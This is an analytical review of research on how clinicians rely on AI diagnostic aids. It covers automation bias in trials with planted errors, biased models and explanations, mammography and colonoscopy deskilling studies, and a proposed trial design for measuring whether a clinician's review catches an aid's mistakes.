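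Four changes in 1,000 may also matter a great deal, and entropy does not measure how serious the consequences are in each case. If the four are cancers that the aid missed, most patients would want the radiologist to stay.

If the radiologist had no way to check the output, a 5% share supports the worry about clinicians as liability sinks, but it does not excuse a radiologist who had time to check the output and did not.

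To tell independent agreement from deference, a hospital could have radiologists record a first reading before they see the aid's output. Suppose their final diagnoses differ from the aid's on four scans. If their first readings differed on only those four, the diagnoses are as much the radiologists' as the aid's. If their first readings differed on 60 and they changed 56 to match the aid, the aid determined those 56 diagnoses, and following up the patients would show whether the radiologists were right to defer. Having to record a first reading may itself make radiologists more careful, so the hospital should also withhold the aid's output on a random sample of ordinary cases and compare the diagnoses.

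## Whether clinicians catch an aid's mistakes

Clinicians who review an aid's output can err by following wrong advice, which can be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. They can also err by rejecting correct advice, which can be a sign of under-reliance, meaning that they give the aid's output less weight than its accuracy warrants.

Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two doctors who use it always reach the correct diagnosis when they reject its wrong advice.

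| | Errors from rejecting right advice (90 cases) | Errors from following wrong advice (10 cases) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Trusting doctor | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Suspicious doctor | 12 | 2 | 14 |

A trial that counted only the wrong advice that doctors followed would make the suspicious doctor look better, because this doctor catches eight of the aid's ten mistakes, even though the doctor makes more errors overall than the aid would alone. A trial in which the aid was always right would make the trusting doctor look better and would not show that this doctor misses more than half of the aid's mistakes. The suspicious doctor follows wrong advice four fewer times than the trusting doctor but rejects right advice ten more times, which is worthwhile if following wrong advice does more than 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

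Many experiments measure only one kind of error. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, for example, tested emergency physicians on X-rays of collapsed lungs using only correct AI outputs, and acknowledges that it can't measure automation bias. It does give some idea of under-reliance. When physicians had missed a subtle case and then received a correct alert, they still did not order a CT scan about a third of the time.

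### The Lahore trials

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences has tested automation bias by planting errors in a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first of these trials, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

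The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the model's unmodified recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data). Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

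These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors, so they understate the harm from wrong recommendations. If the groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that had them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read its advice was probably larger.

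The trial is less informative about under-reliance. The group with error-free advice still got almost one in ten top diagnoses wrong. Some of those doctors may never have looked at the advice, and others may have read it and disagreed.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include such a group. Its trained doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources. But scores from the two trials are evidently not comparable, because doctors who had a model without planted errors scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in the later one. So the gap between 42.6% and the 73.3% scored by doctors given advice with errors in half the cases doesn't show that such advice is better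 than none.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors again had six cases and optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained clinically significant errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a reminder of how far to trust it, and a rating of each recommendation. The rating averaged the output of three language models from different families and was shown as a number and a traffic-light colour.

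The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide enough that the true benefit could be trivial or nearly as large as the harm from planted errors in the first trial. Doctors received both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, because a benchmark score is the same for every case and can't help a doctor decide which advice to doubt.

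A traffic light like this helps only if the other models disagree with ChatGPT when it is wrong. They probably will if a researcher inserted the error. They are less likely to disagree with a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, because language models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes.

### A biased model and its explanations

An aid's mistakes might be easier to catch when they are consistent, particularly if clinicians can see what the aid based its answer on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure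 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which part of the X-ray each prediction was based on. For a biased model, the map might highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

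| AI prediction | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased predictions by only 2.3 points, and that difference could be due to chance (−2.7 to 7.2).

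These results give a rough idea of how good an aid has to be. Without heat maps, a prediction from the biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it, so an aid that mixed the two would help on average only if fewer than about 20% of its predictions were of the biased kind. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%.

An acceptable average can still hide harm to one group of patients, such as those over 80. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera of Yale University and co-authors point out that deferring to a model may help the patients for whom it works well and harm the others.

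Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics. Clinicians today may be warier, but the Lahore doctors had learned to criticise AI output and their accuracy still fell when it was wrong.

### Whether reasons in plain language help

A heat map may be a poor explanation, because the clinician has to work out why the highlighted area matters. A language model can generate an explanation in words. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared such explanations with heat maps, sets of similar images and a bare prediction with a confidence level. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

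In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them. When the AI was right, seeing its prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and seeing the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and the prediction with an explanation lowered it by 21.1. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They still gave the best average result because the AI was right on most images. Based on these figures, explanations would do worse than predictions alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

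In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin condition from a photograph. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence.

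That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence that physicians catch errors. They were wrong so often without AI that a bad prediction could not lower their accuracy much. A doctor who would have misdiagnosed Lyme disease anyway can adopt the AI's wrong answer and get the same score.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This comparison is more useful because both groups did the same task, but part of it has a similar problem. The study classes participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two cases that the AI got wrong, would have a 78% chance of being classed as deferential. The definition therefore partly explains why deferential participants had performed worse before they saw the AI's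 advice.

It is also unclear whether physicians do better without explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they performed best with the prediction alone. That raised their accuracy by about 8 points more than the written explanations did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The written explanations helped physicians match their confidence more closely to their accuracy.

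Other research finds modest benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI that gave no explanations and 82.7% with AI that did, although 20 did worse with the explanations. A radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that the format of the advice mattered greatly. A plain answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

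Experience appears to offer more protection, at least on a task that clinicians can do well unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even the experts did badly. The study is a better test of resistance to bad advice than the skin experiment because these radiologists' accuracy had plenty of room to fall.

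### An aid that makes its own mistakes

Researchers can study the errors an aid makes on its own instead of planting errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) took this approach with 13 family doctors in Madrid. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, mostly about conditions that are hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctors. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

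The hidden suggestions make it possible to estimate how often doctors would have agreed with the assistant anyway.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor agreed when it was visible | Doctor agreed when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion made the same mistake in 57% of cases. Doctors who didn't see the suggestion made that mistake 40% of the time (last column), so the suggestion may account for only about 17 percentage points. This estimate is uncertain, because the adjusted interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points.

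Seeing a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points, almost the same amount as seeing a wrong one. The doctors were evidently willing to take advice but showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. They still benefited overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The main result counted up to three diagnoses per consultation. After adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without.

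Rejecting a wrong suggestion also did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The totals imply that doctors who saw a wrong suggestion ranked the correct condition first in only 6 of 51 cases, compared with 14 of 47 for those who did not see it. This assumes that doctors who agreed with a right suggestion were right. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a wrong suggestion can distract doctors who don't adopt it.

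### AI alone against a physician with AI

Several trials bear on the claim by Emanuel and his co-authors that on some tasks AI alone beats a physician who uses it. In the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The table shows their scores and those from two later trials, with medians in the first row and means in the others.

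| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US physicians, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan, 2024–2025 | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| US clinicians with a customised GPT-4, 2026 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to physicians' scores in the first trial (2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8), even though the model scored much higher by itself. One reason may be that the researchers had carefully developed instructions for the model, whereas many of the physicians had hardly used it before. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Graders gave points for evidence for and against each diagnosis and for next steps, and none for blank answers. A language model can fill in every box in seconds, but a physician who is short of time may leave out something they know. The 16-point gap between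 the model and unaided physicians therefore doesn't measure how much more often the model found the right diagnosis.

Inexperience does not seem to be the main problem, because training did not close the gap. In the earlier Pakistani trial, trained physicians gained 27.5 points from access to a model, but the model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than they did (5.5 to 17.5).

Redesigning the software may help more. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases and scoring method as Goh's team. Their version of GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its analysis with the clinician's, and commented on where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% if they answered after. Neither average differed significantly from the AI's 87%, but the trial was too small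 to rule out a modest gap.

Their 75% score without AI also needs some caution. It comes from the answers clinicians gave before they saw the AI's analysis and revised them, so a second look at the case may explain part of their improvement. After they used the AI, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Comparisons on other tasks have not clearly favoured either the aid alone or clinicians using it. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 92 physicians who made decisions about managing patients, in which GPT-4 alone did about as well as physicians using it. In the Madrid study, doctors who saw the assistant's suggestions did not differ significantly from the assistant alone, but the estimate was very imprecise. The assistant's results also depended on the doctor, whose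 conversation supplied all its information about the patient.

Clinicians with AI did not clearly beat AI alone in any of these trials. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict what it calls the "fundamental theorem of informatics", that a human and a computer together outperform either one alone. But the results don't show that AI always does better alone, since the gap between AI alone and clinicians with AI nearly disappeared in the trial with redesigned software. The written cases, like other simulated cases, also left clinicians little to correct.

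### When a person adds accuracy

A clinician can improve on an aid only if the clinician is sometimes right when the aid is wrong, and can recognise those cases.

Suppose the aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor working alone is right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. The doctor will be right in 8 of the 10 cases that the aid gets wrong, and wrong in 18 of the 90 that it gets right. A doctor who always chose the right answer in these 26 disagreements would get 98 cases right, compared with 90 for one who always followed the aid. To do better than the aid alone, the doctor has to choose correctly in more than 18 of the 26, or about 69%.

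Now suppose the doctor and the aid tend to find the same cases difficult, so that the doctor is right in only 2 of the 10 cases the aid gets wrong. Even if the doctor settled every disagreement correctly, only 92 diagnoses would be correct. To improve on the aid, the doctor would have to settle more than 86% of disagreements correctly.

If a better aid is right in 98 cases and its mistakes are again unrelated to the doctor's, the figure rises to more than 92%.

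There is some evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, AI tended to do better when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. A doctor might therefore follow the aid on faint rashes and be more sceptical of it on atypical ones. But the examples come from a small set of images, so this rule would need testing before anyone taught it.

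Recognising which of the two is right seems to be the harder condition to meet. The Madrid doctors followed good and bad suggestions almost equally readily, and a biased model misled US clinicians even when a heat map highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray. But the 2026 Lahore trial suggests that a signal about each case can help doctors decide when to disagree with the aid. A clinician who has information the aid lacks, such as a patient's worsening pain, may not need such a signal.

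### Rare errors in ordinary work

Researchers plant errors in an aid's advice because natural errors are too rare to study in a small experiment. If an aid is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor who diagnoses six cases with it will probably never see a mistake. Planting errors in three of the six ensures that there are mistakes to catch, but it also makes doctors who distrust the aid look better than they would at the natural error rate.

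In the first table, the trusting doctor makes 8 errors per 100 cases and the suspicious doctor makes 14. If the aid were wrong in half the cases and both behaved as before, the trusting doctor would make about 31 errors and the suspicious doctor about 17. An intervention that made doctors more suspicious of all advice could therefore do well in a trial like those in Lahore but harm patients whose doctors use an accurate aid. The 2026 cues may do better, since the traffic light could also reassure doctors about good advice. But the overall score does not show how much of the gain came from suspicion and how much from reassurance.

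Behaviour may also change with the error rate. A doctor who finds an obvious mistake in the second case will probably read the third more carefully, whereas one whose aid has been right for months may stop checking. That would make doctors worse at catching errors in practice than in experiments. But in practice they can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone. Planted-error trials can't show which effect is larger.

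Studies of ordinary care avoid this problem, but often cannot show whether the clinician or the aid was right. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They could see the list before deciding, so they might have agreed with it because it was accurate, because they deferred to it, or both.

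*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in a randomised trial with real patients. Notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment were statistically indistinguishable from those by doctors who had not. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result is reassuring about doctors' everyday habits, but such a comparison would not detect a few copied mistakes among many routine notes.

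According to the review *Black Box Warning*, one study examined electrocardiograms that older software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught most of the errors but accepted them in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Because the study included only wrong readings, it can't measure how often clinicians rejected correct ones.

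### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would use the mistakes an aid makes in ordinary practice and count both kinds of error. A group of hospitals could run diagnostic software on every emergency patient with chest pain and randomly decide whether each patient's doctor sees the output. Cases where the doctor doesn't see it would show how well doctors and the software each do alone, and the other cases would show how well they do together. A doctor would still diagnose every patient.

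Researchers would have to follow everyone, including patients sent home, because a missed heart attack may only become apparent later. Specialists who didn't know what the doctor had seen would decide the correct diagnosis. Before the trial began, researchers would also have to agree how to weigh a missed heart attack against an unnecessary night in hospital.

The trial would have to be large. If the software were wrong for 5% of patients, a trial of 8,000 would include about 400 errors, and doctors would see the software's output in half of those cases. Suppose doctors who don't see the output diagnose half of these cases correctly. The trial would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 36% among doctors who do see it. If the software were wrong for only 1% of patients, the trial would need 40,000 patients. Both sample sizes are somewhat too low, because results for patients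 who share a doctor are not independent.

Such a trial would be better at comparing diagnoses than patients' health, because doctors would still decide how to treat every patient. But it could show whether a doctor's review makes the software's diagnoses safer. Hospitals would have good evidence for keeping the review if doctors who saw the output made fewer harmful errors than the software would have made alone. If doctors made more, despite having time to check, hospitals would need a reason other than accuracy to keep requiring their approval.

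## How clinicians change as they work with an aid

Most experiments on whether clinicians catch an aid's mistakes last an hour or two. In practice, a clinician may use the same aid for years and will adapt to it. Within a shift, they may learn when it tends to be right and change how much evidence they need before diagnosing disease. Over months, they may search less carefully where it has marked nothing. Over years, their skills may fade, and clinicians who trained with the aid may never acquire them. Loss of skill matters most for accountability, because a clinician who can't judge a case unaided can't defend the diagnosis they sign.

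### Alarms and silence

Acting on an aid's alarms is different from relying on the aid when it raises none. A radiologist may dismiss most of the marks an aid puts on mammograms and still feel reassured by a mammogram with no marks.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women who attend breast screening, 10 have cancer. The aid marks the mammograms of nine women with cancer and 300 of the 990 without it. A woman's chance of having cancer is then 2.9% if the aid marked her mammogram and 0.14% if it did not. As long as the aid keeps performing as it has, a radiologist who knows this should recall a marked woman for further tests on weaker evidence than an unmarked one.

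Radiologists learn about false alarms much faster than about missed cancers. When an aid marks a harmless spot, a closer look or another test soon shows that the spot is harmless. But if the aid misses one cancer in ten and leaves 691 mammograms unmarked, nothing directs radiologists to the one with the missed cancer. That cancer may be discovered a year or two later as a lump, perhaps at another hospital. If a software update made the aid miss two cancers in ten, there would be 2 cancers among 692 unmarked mammograms, and no radiologist would notice the change in ordinary work.

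People sometimes give too little weight to an aid's signal that nothing is wrong, as students did with a reliable green light in Douer and Meyer's study. Clinicians using a mammography aid seem to have done the opposite, trusting it too much when it flagged nothing.

### Mammography aids in Britain

An early British trial tested ImageChecker, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty readers, mostly radiologists and radiographers, judged 180 cases with and without it. On average, the aid did not significantly change how many cancers they recalled or how many healthy women they cleared.

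*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers did when the aid failed. The study used 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had missed. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the aid's marks, and 19 other readers later judged them without the marks.

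| What the aid did | Cancers recalled by readers with the aid | Cancers recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the readers without the aid may have been better. They recalled more cancers than the other group even among those the aid had marked correctly, although that difference could be due to chance. If the difference reflects ability, it still leaves unexplained about 16 of the 25 points separating the groups on unmarked cancers.

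Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks. Or they may have noticed a doubtful spot and taken the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it. The aid's designers meant it only to draw attention to spots, so readers who dismissed a spot this way would have been using the aid for a judgment it was not designed to support.

The readers also seem not to have noticed how often the aid was failing. Of the 10 readers (out of 20) who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Some readers said informally that they adjust to how many cancers they expect and how many they expect the aid to miss. These remarks are the only evidence in these studies, and weak evidence, that readers move their threshold within a session.

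Relying on the absence of marks also had a benefit. Readers with the aid correctly cleared 94% of unmarked healthy women, compared with 88% for readers without it. Among the 1,000 women in the earlier example, that difference would spare about 41 healthy women a recall, but readers would miss about one extra cancer for every 4,000 women screened. The reduction in recalls would be smaller in ordinary screening, where readers recall far fewer healthy women than they did in the experiment. A health service might accept this trade-off, but here it would have resulted from readers' habits, without anyone deciding on it.

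Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes a similar but smaller effect in another study. Doctors found 37.4% of the cancers the aid didn't mark when they worked without it and 30.1% when they worked with it. Their results for the cancers it did mark barely changed.

The aid had no average effect in the British trial, but its effect differed between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) showed this by reanalysing the trial's data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled.

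For the 44 weaker readers, the aid raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or less than one extra cancer per reader. For the six best readers, it lowered detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about two cancers per reader. The aid had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the hardest, where the best readers had most to contribute.

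The researchers grouped the readers after seeing the results. Some of the six best readers may also have been lucky when they read without the aid, and if so, their scores would have fallen anyway. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because with the aid these six found only about 26% of the hardest cancers, fewer than the 29% that the weaker readers found without it. But six readers and 15 cancers are too few to be sure.

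Newer aids do better. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two people. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not increase. The British results are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of screening with a modern aid, but they are more useful as a warning that average results can be good even while some readers contribute less and less.

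### Colonoscopy before and after AI in Poland

Clinicians may get good results with an aid even if they have become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, investigated this at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The aid marks possible growths on the live video. Endoscopists who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers.

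After the centres introduced the aid in late 2021, it switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the aid in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the aid in place. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

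In colonoscopies performed without the aid, clinicians found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before it was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

There are reasons to doubt that this was deskilling. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier endoscopists may also have spent less time on each examination, but the study did not measure this.

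With the aid on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. If they had lost skill but the aid had worked as well as it did in trials, one might expect a rate at least as high as the original 28.4%. The rate may have been lower because there were fewer adenomas to find or because endoscopists were less attentive on all days, but the difference could also be due to chance.

Most of the fall also came from five of the 19 endoscopists, all women, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women's drop could be partly chance too, because a group with an unusually high rate over three months will often do worse over the next three. But the same pattern would appear if working with the aid had hurt the best endoscopists' performance most, as seems to have happened with the best mammogram readers.

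Even if the aid caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These endoscopists averaged 27.6 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within months. They may have got used to the aid's help and concentrated less when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI makes clinicians less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while an aid was on. Inattention can harm patients as much as lost skill can, but it should be easier to reverse.

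### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without an aid, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates measure something slightly different from the Polish rates.

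| Endoscopists | Before the aid | With the aid | Without the aid, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish endoscopists' unaided work, the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect in Poland may therefore have been real but temporary, which would fit inattention better than lost skill. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

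The Norwegian trial is only moderately reassuring about experienced endoscopists. Its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The aid also didn't improve these endoscopists' results while it was on. They may have paid little attention to it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If they didn't rely on the aid, they had little reason to lose skill by using it.

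In the less experienced group, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues discuss another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". But clinicians also had plenty of time for ordinary learning during those three years.

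### Trainees

Trainees who learn with an aid may never acquire the skill that experienced clinicians risk losing. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, call this "never skilling" and distinguish it from "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn bad habits from an aid. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined randomised trials and found that aids clearly help beginners while switched on, but it is less certain whether the benefit lasts.

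There is some evidence that training with an aid can improve clinicians' later work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with an aid and three who had not. Each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies independently, without AI. Those who had trained with the aid found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also appeared to spend about a minute longer examining the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully, though 38% of the examination times were missing.

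With 6,000 patients, the difference in detection is unlikely to be due to chance if the patients are treated as independent. But each group had only three endoscopists, so one unusually careful person among those who trained with AI could account for much of the gap.

Trainees may learn more from an aid when they can check its advice quickly. An endoscopist can look closely at a spot the aid has marked within seconds, and a laboratory can later confirm what it was. A medical student who reads a chatbot's list of possible diagnoses has no such way to check it.

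In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started out weakest, and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students apparently could tell that it had changed their answers but not whether it had improved them. Because the exercise lasted a single session, it can't show that anyone lost or failed to gain a skill, but it suggests that students who practise with a chatbot need a teacher to tell them when it has misled them.

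### Whether losing a skill matters

Losing a skill may be harmless if the aid is always available. Few people worry that accountants are slower at long division than they used to be. If a less skilled clinician with an aid finds more disease than a highly skilled one without one, patients are better off.

To support this argument, a study has to compare clinicians who use an aid with clinicians who have never relied on one. Budzyń and colleagues warn that many trials may not do this. If working with an aid makes endoscopists less attentive without it, trials in which the same endoscopists work both with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. A large American study largely avoids the problem by comparing separate hospitals. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals. Researchers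 randomly chose 42 of the hospitals to receive the devices, and detection improved there compared with 97 control hospitals, whatever the endoscopist's skill.

An aid that weakens clinicians' unaided skill can still benefit patients overall, even though software goes down, contracts end, and clinicians move to hospitals with different equipment. Clinicians would have to work without the aid very often for the harm to outweigh a substantial benefit. Suppose endoscopists found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had an aid, and years later find them in 32% with the aid on and 22% with it off. The average patient is still better off unless the aid is off more than 40% of the time. A hospital can also postpone routine colonoscopies until the software is working. Outages are more dangerous in an emergency department, where a patient with chest pain can't wait.

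Unfamiliar cases are a better reason than outages to preserve clinicians' skill, because everyone knows when the aid is down, but an aid that can't recognise a kind of cancer marks nothing and appears to be working normally. The most important skill to preserve is therefore finding what the aid misses. Hospitals rely on this skill when they require a clinician to review the aid's output. If clinicians lose it, their review adds little, and it is hard to justify making them answer alone for what the aid missed.

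### Warnings and practice without the aid

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports experiments on whether warnings reduce over-reliance on an aid. Telling participants about the aid's drawbacks had no effect in the first experiment, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance in the second. A third experiment, with rarer targets, gave a similar result. It is less clear whether a warning would still work after a clinician had seen the aid be right for a year.

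Ong and colleagues recommend borrowing from airlines, which encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good or the workload is low. They propose a minimum amount of unaided practice for clinicians, unannounced breaks from AI, and simulations in which the aid fails. They also suggest that trainees might need basic competence before they can use AI in clinical care. These proposals rest mainly on experience in aviation, not on trials in hospitals.

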